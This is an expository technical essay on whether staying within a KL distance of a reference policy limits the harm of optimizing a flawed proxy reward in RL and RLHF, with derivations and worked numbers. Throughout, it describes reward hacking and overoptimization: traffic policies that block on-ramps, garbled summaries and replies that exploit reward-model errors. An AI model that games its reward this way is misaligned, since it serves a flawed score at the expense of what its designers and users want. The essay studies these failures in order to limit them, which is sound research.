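# Does distance from a reference policy limit the harm of optimizing a flawed proxy?

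## What is extremal Goodhart, and why might distance limit its cost?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in 1975, writing about British monetary policy. The term now refers more generally to what goes wrong when someone optimizes a measure instead of what it stands for. In machine learning, the measure is a proxy reward, a number that training increases in place of the true reward, which is what the designers want but usually cannot write down.

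When the average speed on a motorway is high, journeys tend to be short, so average speed looks like a reasonable proxy for short journeys. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) confirmed in a simulator that the two go together under ordinary human driving. They then used average speed as the reward for a program that controlled a few autonomous cars among many human drivers. The program was trained by reinforcement learning, in which it tried actions, received a reward for each, and shifted towards those that had brought higher rewards. This training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The resulting policy blocked the on-ramps with its own cars, which let traffic on the main road flow freely and raised the average speed, but left the drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

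The language-model case has more steps because the designers also have to train the proxy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wanted a model that writes good short summaries of Reddit posts, but nobody has a formula for a good summary. They first trained a language model to imitate human-written summaries. A language model picks one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another, so it is already a policy. Next they showed labellers pairs of summaries and asked which was better. From these comparisons, about 65,000 by the end of the project, they trained a reward model, a second network that takes in a post and a summary and outputs a single score. Finally, they ran reinforcement learning on the first model with that score as the reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The score is the proxy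 reward, and the imitation-trained model, from which optimization starts, is the reference policy.

With moderate optimization, labellers preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written ones. When the researchers optimized much harder against an earlier version of the reward model, the score kept rising while labellers liked the summaries less and less, which is called overoptimization. One overoptimized summary, of a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics, began, "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???"

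Both are cases of extremal Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimization making the statistical relationship between goal and proxy collapse. The effect is extremal when selection for the proxy pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. The paper's other three kinds are regressional Goodhart (selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise), causal Goodhart (the intervention itself breaks the link between proxy and goal) and adversarial Goodhart (somebody with other aims exploits the proxy). In the paper's simplest model, a regulator permits only states of the world whose proxy value is above a threshold. When the threshold is low, most of the permitted states are ordinary. As it rises, the ordinary states drop out, leaving only unusual ones that happen to produce extreme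 scores.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways extremal Goodhart can arise. In model insufficiency, someone fits a simple relationship, such as a straight line, to data that follow a curve too slight to notice over the observed range. In a change of regime, the relationship is correct within the observed range, but a different one applies elsewhere. For example, a wind gauge may read accurately up to the speed it was designed for and too low above that, so readings near its maximum accompany far more damage than the lower readings would suggest.

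A reward model suffers from model insufficiency, and *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows why more data of the same sort does not fix it. Training picks the parameters that best predict human choices among replies sampled from the reference policy. If no parameters reproduce human judgement exactly, the ones that do best on those replies are generally not the ones that would do best on the optimized policy's replies, even with unlimited labels on the reference's replies. *A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024) places the start of the trouble at the point where the directions in which the proxy and the goal increase fastest become more than 90 degrees apart. Beyond that point, a small step in the direction that raises the proxy fastest lowers the goal. This definition is clear, but using it as a test requires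 computing the direction in which the goal increases fastest, and a designer who could do that would not need a proxy.

### Measuring the distance

If the trouble lies far from ordinary behaviour, an obvious remedy is to stay close to ordinary behaviour, and that requires a measure of closeness. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of the new policy $\pi$ from the reference $\pi_0$:

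$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The KL divergence of the new policy from the reference is the average of the logarithm of each outcome $y$'s probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference, with outcomes weighted by how often the new policy produces them. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the policies are identical and is never negative.

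Suppose that the reference produces some outcome 1% of the time, and that training raises this to 50% while leaving everything else in its old proportions. The divergence is

$$0.5\,\ln\frac{0.50}{0.01}+0.5\,\ln\frac{0.50}{0.99}\approx 1.96-0.34\approx 1.61 \text{ nats.}$$

Making the outcome certain would require a distance of $\ln 100$, or 4.61 nats. If the reference produced the outcome only once in a million tries, raising its probability to 50% would require 6.21 nats. The required distance grows only logarithmically as the outcome becomes rarer. This outcome is ten thousand times rarer than the first, but raising it to 50% requires less than four times the distance.

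The measure is asymmetric because it averages over what the new policy does. A policy that never again produces something the reference produced half the time can be only 0.69 nats away. A policy that starts producing something to which the reference gives zero probability is infinitely far away. This limit doesn't apply to language models because, as Ackermann and colleagues point out, their output layer gives every possible string some positive probability. The formula also doesn't account for how bad an outcome is. Raising an output's probability from 1% to 50% adds 1.61 nats whether the output is a spelling mistake or a leaked password.

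In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) aimed for a divergence of 6 nats when they trained a model to continue stories in vividly descriptive language, and 10 nats when they wanted a cheerful tone. By comparison, the gymnastics summary came from a policy at a divergence of about 250.

### The claim

RLHF training typically subtracts a penalty from the reward, proportional to the policy's KL divergence from the reference. One of several reasons early papers gave for this penalty is that it limits the harm of optimizing a flawed reward model. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that it keeps the policy from moving too far from "the range where r is valid", where r is the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues gave the same reason a year later, and recent accounts such as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still present the penalty as a guard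 against the exploitation of reward-model errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes limiting the consequences of such errors as the penalty's main purpose.

In the strongest form of the argument, the proxy may be wildly wrong about most of what a policy could do, but it agrees with the goal on the behaviour that the reference ordinarily produces, because that is where people checked the two against each other. If optimization moves the policy only a limited distance from the reference, the policy cannot put much probability on behaviour that the reference almost never produces. It therefore acts mostly where the proxy is sound, so the improvements it finds there are real and the loss from other behaviour stays small. In the traffic case, human drivers almost never stop on an on-ramp and stay there, so a policy kept close to human driving would have had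 to give up blocking the ramps.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved a version of this. They require only that proxy and true reward be positively correlated over the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. The two can disagree by any amount where the reference seldom or never goes. They then derive a lower bound on the change in true reward. Up to a scaling factor, the bound is the gain in proxy reward minus a term that grows with distance from the reference and shrinks as the correlation approaches one. If a policy's proxy gain exceeds that term, it must have higher true reward than the reference. The theorem does not guarantee that such a policy exists.

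Laidlaw and colleagues also measure distance differently from ordinary practice. They replace KL with the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large probability ratios much more heavily. They also compare how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there, whereas the usual penalty compares only the policies' choices of action in a given situation. They say that the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF has no such guarantee, although it seems to work well for language models. The best proof that distance limits harm therefore applies to a limit that few training runs impose, and the claim needs other support for the usual KL penalty.

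### Where people checked the proxy, and where the policy started

The argument treats the validated distribution and the reference policy as the same thing. The validated distribution is the range of behaviour on which somebody compared the proxy with the true reward, and the reference policy is the policy from which distance is measured. The two coincide if every label is for a sample from the reference policy, and the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues assumes that they do. In actual projects, the validated distribution includes some behaviour that the reference policy rarely produces, and it leaves out some behaviour that the reference policy does produce.

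Human labels sometimes cover a wider range of outputs than the reference policy produces. Stiennon and colleagues showed labellers summaries from the reference, the policy in training, the people who wrote the posts and various baselines, but the KL penalty measured distance only from the reference, an imitation-trained model. In one version of their method, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting labels on fresh samples from the changing policy and retrained the reward model 19 times, while the KL penalty stayed tied to the original model. A policy trained this way can be far from its reference and still produce outputs like those people have labelled, in which case its KL divergence overstates the danger. Ackermann and colleagues get part of the same effect without new labels. They reweight the old comparisons by their probability ratios so that the reward model fits best on what the policy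 now writes, and their policies beat those of standard RLHF on a summarization task and a chatbot task.

The opposite case, in which the reference can produce many things that no labeller has seen, is more worrying. Even if all of the roughly 130,000 summaries in 65,000 comparisons had come from the reference, a reply that it writes once in a million times would have about an 88% chance of not appearing among them. Yet making that reply half of everything the policy writes moves the policy only 6.21 nats from the reference, well inside the 10 that Ziegler and colleagues allowed when training a policy to write in a cheerful tone. A policy can therefore stay near the reference and still often write replies that no labeller has judged.

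Prompts can shift as well. The KL penalty compares two policies on the training prompts, so it doesn't measure how either policy behaves, or how well the proxy works, on other kinds of prompts. The proxy held up well when Stiennon and colleagues tested their larger reward model, trained on Reddit posts, on summaries of news articles. It agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, about as often as labellers agreed with one another (66.9%). They had to run the test to find this out, because no calculation of the distance between policies could have shown it.

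Checking a proxy against human judgements is less useful if those judgements miss the goal. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarizers on 60,000 human judgements and found that they copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Labellers preferred the results to human-written summaries in 96% of comparisons for Reddit and 84% for news. The copied summaries were mostly accurate, but the researchers concluded that the labellers had been judging something other than the intended quality, perhaps because copying is quick to verify. The model already copied occasionally before this training, so the proxy and the goal differed in the middle of the checked range, where staying close to the reference offers little protection.

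### What counts as a loss

The claim that distance limits the harm of a bad proxy can refer to quite different harms. The mildest is forgone gains, the shortfall from the best policy that training on the true reward could have found. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures harm this way and bounds the gap between the trained policy and the optimal one. A distance limit can itself cause such a shortfall. According to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), the improvement in expected true reward over the reference cannot exceed the square root of the KL divergence, so a tight limit restricts the benefit of optimization as well as the harm. Forgone gains can include safety. Stiennon and colleagues remark that a car that imitates human drivers may be substantially less safe than one optimized for what people want from driving.

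A second loss is doing worse than the reference, so that the designers would have been better off leaving the policy alone. This is how Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking, and their traffic figures show both losses side by side. On their scale, where higher is better, the human-like reference scored −2,280 in true reward and a policy trained directly on the true reward scored −930. Optimizing average speed with no restraint gave −57,380, a collapse to far below the reference. With a KL charge on actions the figure was −1,330, which beats the reference and leaves some 400 points of possible improvement unclaimed. (That is the result for the best strength of charge among those they tried, judged by the true reward. A designer who has only the proxy cannot choose the strength that way.)

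Catastrophe is a third kind of outcome, a loss so large or so hard to reverse that no run of ordinary gains makes up for it. Blocked ramps in a simulator and garbled summaries are far less serious. Catastrophe needs separate treatment because an average can conceal it. A policy may do slightly better than its reference on nearly every occasion and ruinously on a very few, and whether its average true reward exceeds the reference's depends on how heavily the true reward counts the ruin. A guarantee about average true reward therefore protects against catastrophe only to the extent that the true reward gives it enough weight. Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" differently, to describe a policy that earns enormous proxy reward while being no better than the model it started from. In the terms used here, that is a complete loss of the hoped-for gains, and their definition doesn't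 require a disaster.

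## How do penalties, training steps and sample counts set the distance?

Distance from the reference policy can limit harm only if something limits the distance. Designers can penalize divergence during training, pick the best of a fixed number of samples without training, or restrict how fast and how long they train. Some of these controls cap how far the policy ends up from its reference, but a limit on the size of each training update does not.

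### Penalties, targets and budgets

With the KL penalty in the form that Ziegler and colleagues used, a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ earns

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, and the coefficient $\beta$ is the amount of reward subtracted per nat. The average penalty over the policy's own replies is $\beta$ times the KL divergence.

The distance therefore depends on the reward model as well as the coefficient. Training keeps moving the policy away from the reference as long as another nat of divergence adds more than $\beta$ points of proxy reward. A policy identical to the reference has no penalty, so any policy that beats the reference on penalized reward must have gained more proxy reward than it loses to the penalty. Its divergence is then less than its proxy gain divided by $\beta$. If scores span 5 points and $\beta$ is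 0.1, the policy can be at most 50 nats away. If the reward model mistakenly gives some strange reply a score of 1,000, the same $\beta$ allows a distance of about 10,000 nats, which is no limit in practice. A penalty with a fixed coefficient is weakest against the largest errors, and if the proxy has no maximum score, it does not guarantee any limit on the distance.

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made the runs hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore adjusted $\beta$ during training to hit a target divergence. At each adjustment they computed the gap between the current divergence and the target as a fraction of the target, and capped this error at 20% in either direction. They then multiplied $\beta$ by one plus a tenth of the error. If the target is 8 nats and the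 policy is at 12, the error is 50%, which is capped at 20%, so $\beta$ rises by 2%. At that rate $\beta$ takes 35 adjustments to double. Because $\beta$ rises only after the divergence has passed the target, the policy can stay beyond the target while $\beta$ catches up.

A hard KL budget $K$ instead rules out every policy whose divergence exceeds $K$, however high its proxy reward. Unlike the penalty and the target, it guarantees a ceiling on divergence that doesn't depend on the reward model. The guarantee holds only if the budget is enforced, most directly by measuring the divergence of each saved version of the policy and discarding those above $K$. But that measurement is normally an average over prompts, so a policy that averages 10 nats could diverge by 1,000 nats on one prompt in a hundred and match the reference on the rest.

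### Drawing samples and keeping the best

Best-of-n involves no training. Someone draws $n$ replies from the reference, scores each with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger $n$ means more optimization, and the resulting policy $\pi_n$ has a ceiling on its distance that anyone can calculate in advance:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi_0)\le \ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The ceiling is 0.64 nats for 4 samples, 1.84 for 16, 5.91 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000.

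To see where the formula comes from, sort all possible replies by score and lay them end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, giving each a stretch as long as its probability under the reference. Drawing a reply from the reference is then the same as picking a point of the interval at random. Best-of-n picks $n$ points and keeps the highest one, $v$, which has probability density $n v^{n-1}$. The divergence of that density from the uniform one is

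$$\int_0^1 n v^{n-1}\ln\!\left(n v^{n-1}\right)dv=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula gives the divergence between two distributions of points. But the policy outputs replies, and every point in a reply's stretch gives the same reply. Merging these points cannot increase the divergence, so the formula is an upper bound on the divergence between the distributions of replies.

Earlier papers treated the formula as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, disproved this with a model that has two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most make the better output certain, which gives a divergence of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, however many samples one draws. The formula gives 5.91 for 1,000 samples and keeps growing with $n$. They showed that the formula is nearly exact when $n$ times the probability of the chosen reply is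 far below one, which is typical of long replies, since any exact wording is rare. It is loose when the reference policy already gives one answer a high probability. With prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", it clearly overstated the divergence at about 20 samples. Because the error is an overestimate, the formula still works as an upper bound.

Best-of-$n$ sampling limits the distance however badly the reward model errs, unlike a fixed $\beta$. A reply must appear among the $n$ draws to be selected, so no reply can become more than $n$ times as likely as it was under the reference. There is also a practical limit, because each further nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) went up to 60,000 samples, which is about 10 nats. The policy that wrote the garbled gymnastics summary reached 250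 nats in an ordinary reinforcement learning run, but getting that far with best-of-$n$ would take around $10^{109}$ samples for a single reply.

The ceiling on distance no longer applies if the number of samples isn't fixed, as when a system keeps drawing until a reply scores above a threshold. Beirami and colleagues give the divergence in this case as $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is the probability that a single draw from the reference passes. The distance is 6.91 nats if one reply in a thousand passes and 13.8 nats if one in a million does. The designer chooses the threshold, but the resulting distance depends on the reward model and the prompt.

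### Limits on each training update

Reinforcement learning uses actions taken by the current policy to estimate which changes would raise the reward. The estimates are reliable only near that policy, so a large step can lower the reward. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) therefore limits each update to a trust region, the set of policies whose KL divergence from the current one is at most a small number $\delta$. The paper's theory called for a penalty on the divergence, which guaranteed that expected reward would never fall from one update to the next if the estimates were exact. But the penalty coefficient had to be so large that the steps would have been tiny, so the practical method used a hard constraint. It limited the average divergence over states because limiting the divergence in every state was impractical.

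When the reward is a proxy, the theory guarantees steady improvement in the proxy but doesn't protect against the proxy being wrong. The constraint is also measured from the policy just before each update, so the trust region moves with the policy after every update.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a simpler successor, proximal policy optimization (PPO). For each sampled action, PPO computes the ratio of the action's probability under the policy being updated to its probability under the policy that collected the data. If the action turned out better than expected, raising its probability improves the training objective only until the ratio reaches $1+\epsilon$. If it turned out worse, lowering its probability helps only until the ratio reaches $1-\epsilon$. This is called clipping, and a typical $\epsilon$ is 0.2. Clipping removes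 the incentive to move the ratio further, but updates driven by other actions can still push it past the limit, so *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) describes clipping as a heuristic constraint. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) showed that clipping has exactly the same gradient as a KL penalty between successive policies with a separate coefficient for each sample, and that this coefficient jumps at the edge of the permitted range.

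Even if every ratio stayed within its range, the total change would have no useful limit. Take an action with a probability of one in a million that keeps turning out better than expected. Each update can raise its current probability by 20%, so after 72 updates it can reach about 50%. Ziegler and colleagues trained their story-continuation policies on two million episodes in batches of 1,024, or roughly 1,950 batches, and each batch reset the starting point for clipping.

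For small changes, KL divergence also grows with the square of the displacement, so ten equal steps in one direction give about a hundred times the divergence of one step. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty for distance from the initial policy, divergence from it grew approximately with the square of the number of training steps. They note that PPO's built-in restraint on moving away from a recent policy makes this growth much slower. However, this restraint does not limit the total distance from the initial policy if training continues.

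The two kinds of restraint are easy to confuse because they often occur together. Ziegler and colleagues used PPO, which restrains change from a recent policy, and added the $\beta$ penalty for distance from the original model, which was the reference. Schulman and colleagues also tested a penalty with an adjustable $\beta$, but theirs was for distance from the previous policy and aimed at a certain divergence per update. Even if every update had met that target, the policy could still have drifted from the reference without limit.

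### When to stop

Early stopping limits the distance if the designer stops training when the measured divergence reaches a chosen value. In the runs of Gao and colleagues, divergence from the initial policy rose throughout training, so stopping at 10 nats would have kept it within 10 nats. If the designer stops after a fixed number of steps instead, they don't know the distance until they measure it. Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty affected true performance in much the same way as early stopping.

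A designer who can't see the true reward can't use either rule to choose a distance. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* offers a rule that requires only a bound on how much the proxy and the true reward disagree. It represents a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Expected reward is a weighted sum of the entries in this list, so each reward function has a fixed direction in the space of occupancy measures along which expected reward increases fastest. The disagreement between the proxy and the true reward is the angle between their directions.

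If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is below 90 degrees, moving straight along the proxy's direction raises both. But the possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, and when training reaches a face, it must turn and follow it. The new direction still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward. Each later face forces another turn, with the same risk.

Let $\theta$ be an upper bound on the angle between proxy and true reward, and let $G$ be the proxy gain per unit of distance when moving straight along the proxy's direction. The rule is to stop as soon as the next step would satisfy

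$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}}<G\sin\theta$$

A step at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy's direction raises the proxy reward by $G\cos\varphi$ per unit of distance. The step is sure to raise the true reward only if $\varphi$ and $\theta$ add up to less than 90 degrees, or equivalently if $\cos\varphi>\sin\theta$. If the bound $\theta$ is 30 degrees, training should stop when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls to half of $G$.

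If $\theta$ is correct, the true reward never falls before the stopping point. If the proxy gain per unit of distance also only decreases during training, as it should approximately do for most algorithms, the stopping point is the best policy on the training path under the worst true reward compatible with $\theta$. The theorem behind the rule also implies that no true reward within the angle $\theta$ ranks a trained policy below its reference if the policy's proxy gain over the reference is at least $G\sin\theta$ times the distance between their occupancy measures. This guarantee, like the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues, requires the proxy gain to be large enough for the distance covered.

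The researchers tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. With unrestricted optimization, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. With the rule, it never fell. The rule prevents results worse than the starting policy's, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This happens because the rule halts training as soon as any compatible true reward might fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising.

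Applying the rule to a language model would be much harder. Occupancy measures take a lot of computation even in moderately large environments, and Ziegler and colleagues' model could in principle produce roughly $10^{113}$ different 24-token continuations of a single prompt. Choosing the bound $\theta$ is a deeper problem. If it is too small, the true reward may in the worst case fall as far as it would have without the rule. The angle also depends on the proxy's values for all behaviour, including behaviour that the reference almost never shows, which is where extremal Goodhart occurs. A designer who has checked the proxy only on ordinary behaviour therefore doesn't know the angle.

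### Total distance and distance per step

The distances quoted so far for language models are totals over a whole reply. A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log-ratios of successive tokens add up, and so do their average divergences. Dividing the total by the number of tokens gives the per-step KL, which is much smaller and can be misleading.

Suppose that at every token the reference is equally likely to choose either of two candidates, and that training shifts the odds to 57% against 43%. This adds about 0.01 nats per token to the distance from the reference, and a reader would hardly notice the difference at any one token. Over 1,000 tokens the distance reaches 10 nats, which is enough for a policy to always do something that the reference would do once in 22,000 replies. Over 10,000 tokens it reaches 100 nats, enough for something that the reference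 would do once in about $10^{43}$ replies.

The relevant distance is the total, because people care about the effects of a whole reply or episode, and how much more likely a bad one can become depends on the total. A low per-step average also doesn't show where the policy changed. All 10 nats may fall on a single token, such as the one that determines whether a program deletes a file.

A per-token limit that is strict for short replies can be very loose for long ones. For descriptive stories, Ziegler and colleagues allowed 6 nats over continuations of 24 tokens, or 0.25 nats per token. The same rate would allow 250 nats over 1,000 tokens. A penalty also becomes looser with length if the designer averages it over tokens instead of summing it, because a reply ten times as long then incurs a tenth of the penalty for the same total divergence.

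Sampling methods also differ in whether their limit on distance grows with reply length. Choosing the best of 16 complete replies keeps the policy within 1.84 nats of the reference, however long the replies are. Blockwise best-of-n instead draws several candidates for the next block of text, keeps the best one and continues from there. Beirami and colleagues proved that its limit is the limit for complete replies multiplied by the average number of blocks. With 16 candidates for each 50-token block, a 1,000-token reply has 20 blocks and a limit of 36.7 nats.

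## What policy does a KL penalty lead to?

For any reference policy, proxy reward and coefficient $\beta$, exactly one policy has the highest penalized reward, and perfect training would produce it. A simple formula gives the probability of each reply under this policy, and so shows which errors in the proxy the penalty can limit.

### Deriving the optimum

Fix one prompt and write $\pi(y)$ for the probability of reply $y$. The penalized objective is

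$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The probabilities must add up to one, so raising one of them means lowering others. At the optimum no such trade can increase $J$, which means that a little extra probability must be worth the same amount on every reply. Differentiating $J$ with respect to $\pi(y)$ gives this worth, and setting it equal to a constant $c$ gives

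$$r(y)-\beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1\right)=c$$

Solving for $\ln\pi(y)$ gives $\ln\pi_0(y)+r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the derivation in this way. The last step is to exponentiate and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}$$

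In words, the optimal policy multiplies each reply's reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and then divides by the total.

A short rearrangement by Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, confirms that this is the maximum. The formula implies that $r(y)=\beta\ln(\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y))+\beta\ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

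The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only maximum. Any other policy's penalized reward is lower by $\beta$ for each nat of divergence from $\pi^*$. Training with a KL penalty therefore amounts to moving the policy towards a fixed target, which the reference, the proxy and $\beta$ determine before training begins.

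A hard KL budget leads to the same family of policies as a KL penalty. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives the same formula for the optimal policy under a budget, with the coefficient set so that the divergence equals the budget. The designer therefore chooses the distance directly instead of through the coefficient.

### What the formula implies

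If the reference gives a reply zero probability, so does $\pi^*$, however high the proxy scores that reply. With finite rewards, every reply that is possible under the reference also stays possible under $\pi^*$. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that a KL penalty stops a policy from collapsing onto a narrow set of outputs. That conclusion is too strong, because a policy can still collapse if the other outputs keep probabilities as small as $10^{-40}$. When the reference is a language model, it gives every string some positive probability, so the zero-probability rule excludes no replies. The penalty's effect then depends on how much the formula can multiply a small probability.

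The ratio between two replies is easier to work with than either probability alone, because $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) derive from this equation that two replies with equal scores keep their relative frequencies at any $\beta$. If the reference gives one correct proof 15 times as often as another and both score 1, the optimal policy also gives it 15 times as often. They also derive that when the scores differ, a rare reply overtakes a common one once its reward advantage exceeds $\beta$ times the logarithm of how many times rarer it is under the reference. They checked this in a small simulation with two groups of high-scoring outputs, one with a reward of 0.75 and the other with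 a reward of 1.0 but about 6.7 times rarer under the reference. The equation predicts a switch at $\beta\approx 0.132$, and the trained policy's preference switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is at most $e^{1/\beta}$ and $Z$ is at least 1, so no reply can become more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the reference. This cap holds even if the proxy scores every reply wrongly within that range. At $\beta=0.1$ the cap is about 22,000, so a reply that the reference gives once in a million times can reach a probability of at most 2.2%. At $\beta=0.05$ the cap is 485 million, and the same reply's probability could rise to nearly 100%. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value, which gives a cap of around $10^{434}$.

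### A rare exploit

Suppose that one reply in a thousand from the reference happens to fool the reward model, which scores it 10, and that every other reply scores 1. Call the fooling reply the exploit and its probability under the optimal policy $p$. The formula then gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{0.001}{0.999}\,e^{9/\beta}$$

| $\beta$ | Probability of the exploit | Average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
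|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6% | 1.05 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 8% | 1.74 | 0.29 |
| 1.5 | 29% | 3.59 | 1.39 |
| 1.3 | 50% | 5.54 | 2.79 |
| 1 | 89% | 9.01 | 5.80 |
| 0.5 | over 99.99% | 10.00 | 6.91 |

As $\beta$ falls, the policy switches from mostly ordinary replies to mostly exploits over a narrow range. Under the reference policy, the log-odds against the exploit are $\ln 999$, or 6.91. The exploit's reward advantage lowers them by $9/\beta$, which is 1.8 at $\beta=5$ and 9 at $\beta=1$. The exploit's probability passes one half when $9/\beta$ exceeds 6.91, at $\beta\approx 1.30$. Because the odds depend exponentially on $1/\beta$, halving $\beta$ from 2 to 1 multiplies the odds of the exploit by 90.

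At $\beta=1$ the penalty works as intended, but using the exploit still raises the score after the penalty. The reference policy scores 1.01 points and has no penalty. A policy that always gave the exploit would score 10 points and lose 6.91 to the penalty, leaving 3.09. The optimal policy keeps some ordinary replies and scores slightly higher, at 3.21 after the penalty.

The exploit's rarity gives limited protection. If the exploit were a thousand times rarer, one in a million, the switch would come at $\beta\approx 0.65$, half the earlier value. If the reward model scored it 100 instead of 10, at the original rarity, the switch would come at $\beta\approx 14$. The switching point depends directly on the size of the proxy's error, but only on the logarithm of the reply's rarity.

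A designer can also run the calculation backwards to find the $\beta$ that keeps the exploit's probability below a chosen level. For 1%, $\beta$ is about 3.9. But this requires knowing the exploit's score and how often the reference produces the exploit, and someone who knew both could correct the reward model instead. Dymetman recommends the same calculation for an easier purpose, choosing what share of answers should be correct when a checker scores each one 1 or 0. The $\beta$ needed for a given share depends on the reference. To reach 90% correct, it should be 0.23 if the reference is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time.

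A large $\beta$ also limits the improvement from good replies. At $\beta=5$, a reply that scores one point more than another gains only 22% in relative frequency, compared with 172% at $\beta=1$. If the 10-point reply were a brilliant answer that the reward model had scored correctly, the formula would hold it to the same 0.6%, and the designer would forgo nearly all of the benefit. If the reply is an exploit, 0.6% is still six times the reference's rate, which matters if the exploit does irreversible damage.

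### The reading as Bayesian updating

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the formula is Bayes' rule. Bayesian updating multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how probable the evidence would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives the posterior. Here the reference is the prior, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ stands in for the probability of the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior.

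To make the correspondence exact, we subtract the highest score from every score, so that none is above zero. This leaves $\pi^*$ unchanged because only differences in reward matter. If a judge then accepts each of the reference's replies with probability $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the accepted replies follow the optimal policy's distribution. In the exploit example at $\beta=1$, the judge accepts every exploit and, on average, one in 8,103 ordinary replies. A million draws from the reference contain about 1,000 exploits and 999,000 ordinary replies. The judge accepts all the exploits and about 123 of the ordinary replies, so exploits make up 89% of the accepted replies.

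Training usually cannot reproduce this posterior exactly, so the goal is the policy with the smallest KL divergence from it among those the network can represent. Statisticians call this variational inference. Korbak and colleagues argue that this interpretation explains why the penalty belongs in the objective. Without the penalty, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring reply, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The penalty makes the target a whole distribution, which is why fine-tuned models can keep much of their original fluency and variety.

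Their account also distinguishes choosing the wrong target from approximating the target badly. Extremal Goodhart is a failure of the first kind. A sampler that matched $\pi^*$ perfectly at $\beta=1$ would still produce the exploit 89% of the time, because updating correctly on false evidence leads to a false conclusion. A statistician might doubt an instrument that gave a reading far outside its usual range, but the factor $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ keeps giving more weight to higher scores, however extreme they are.

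Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their reading offers little guidance on choosing $\beta$. The equivalence describes the policy that penalized training reaches if it converges. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) expresses doubt that the formal result extends to runs that rely on early stopping instead of a penalty, and treats it as only suggestive of what happens in practice.

### Best-of-n and soft best-of-n

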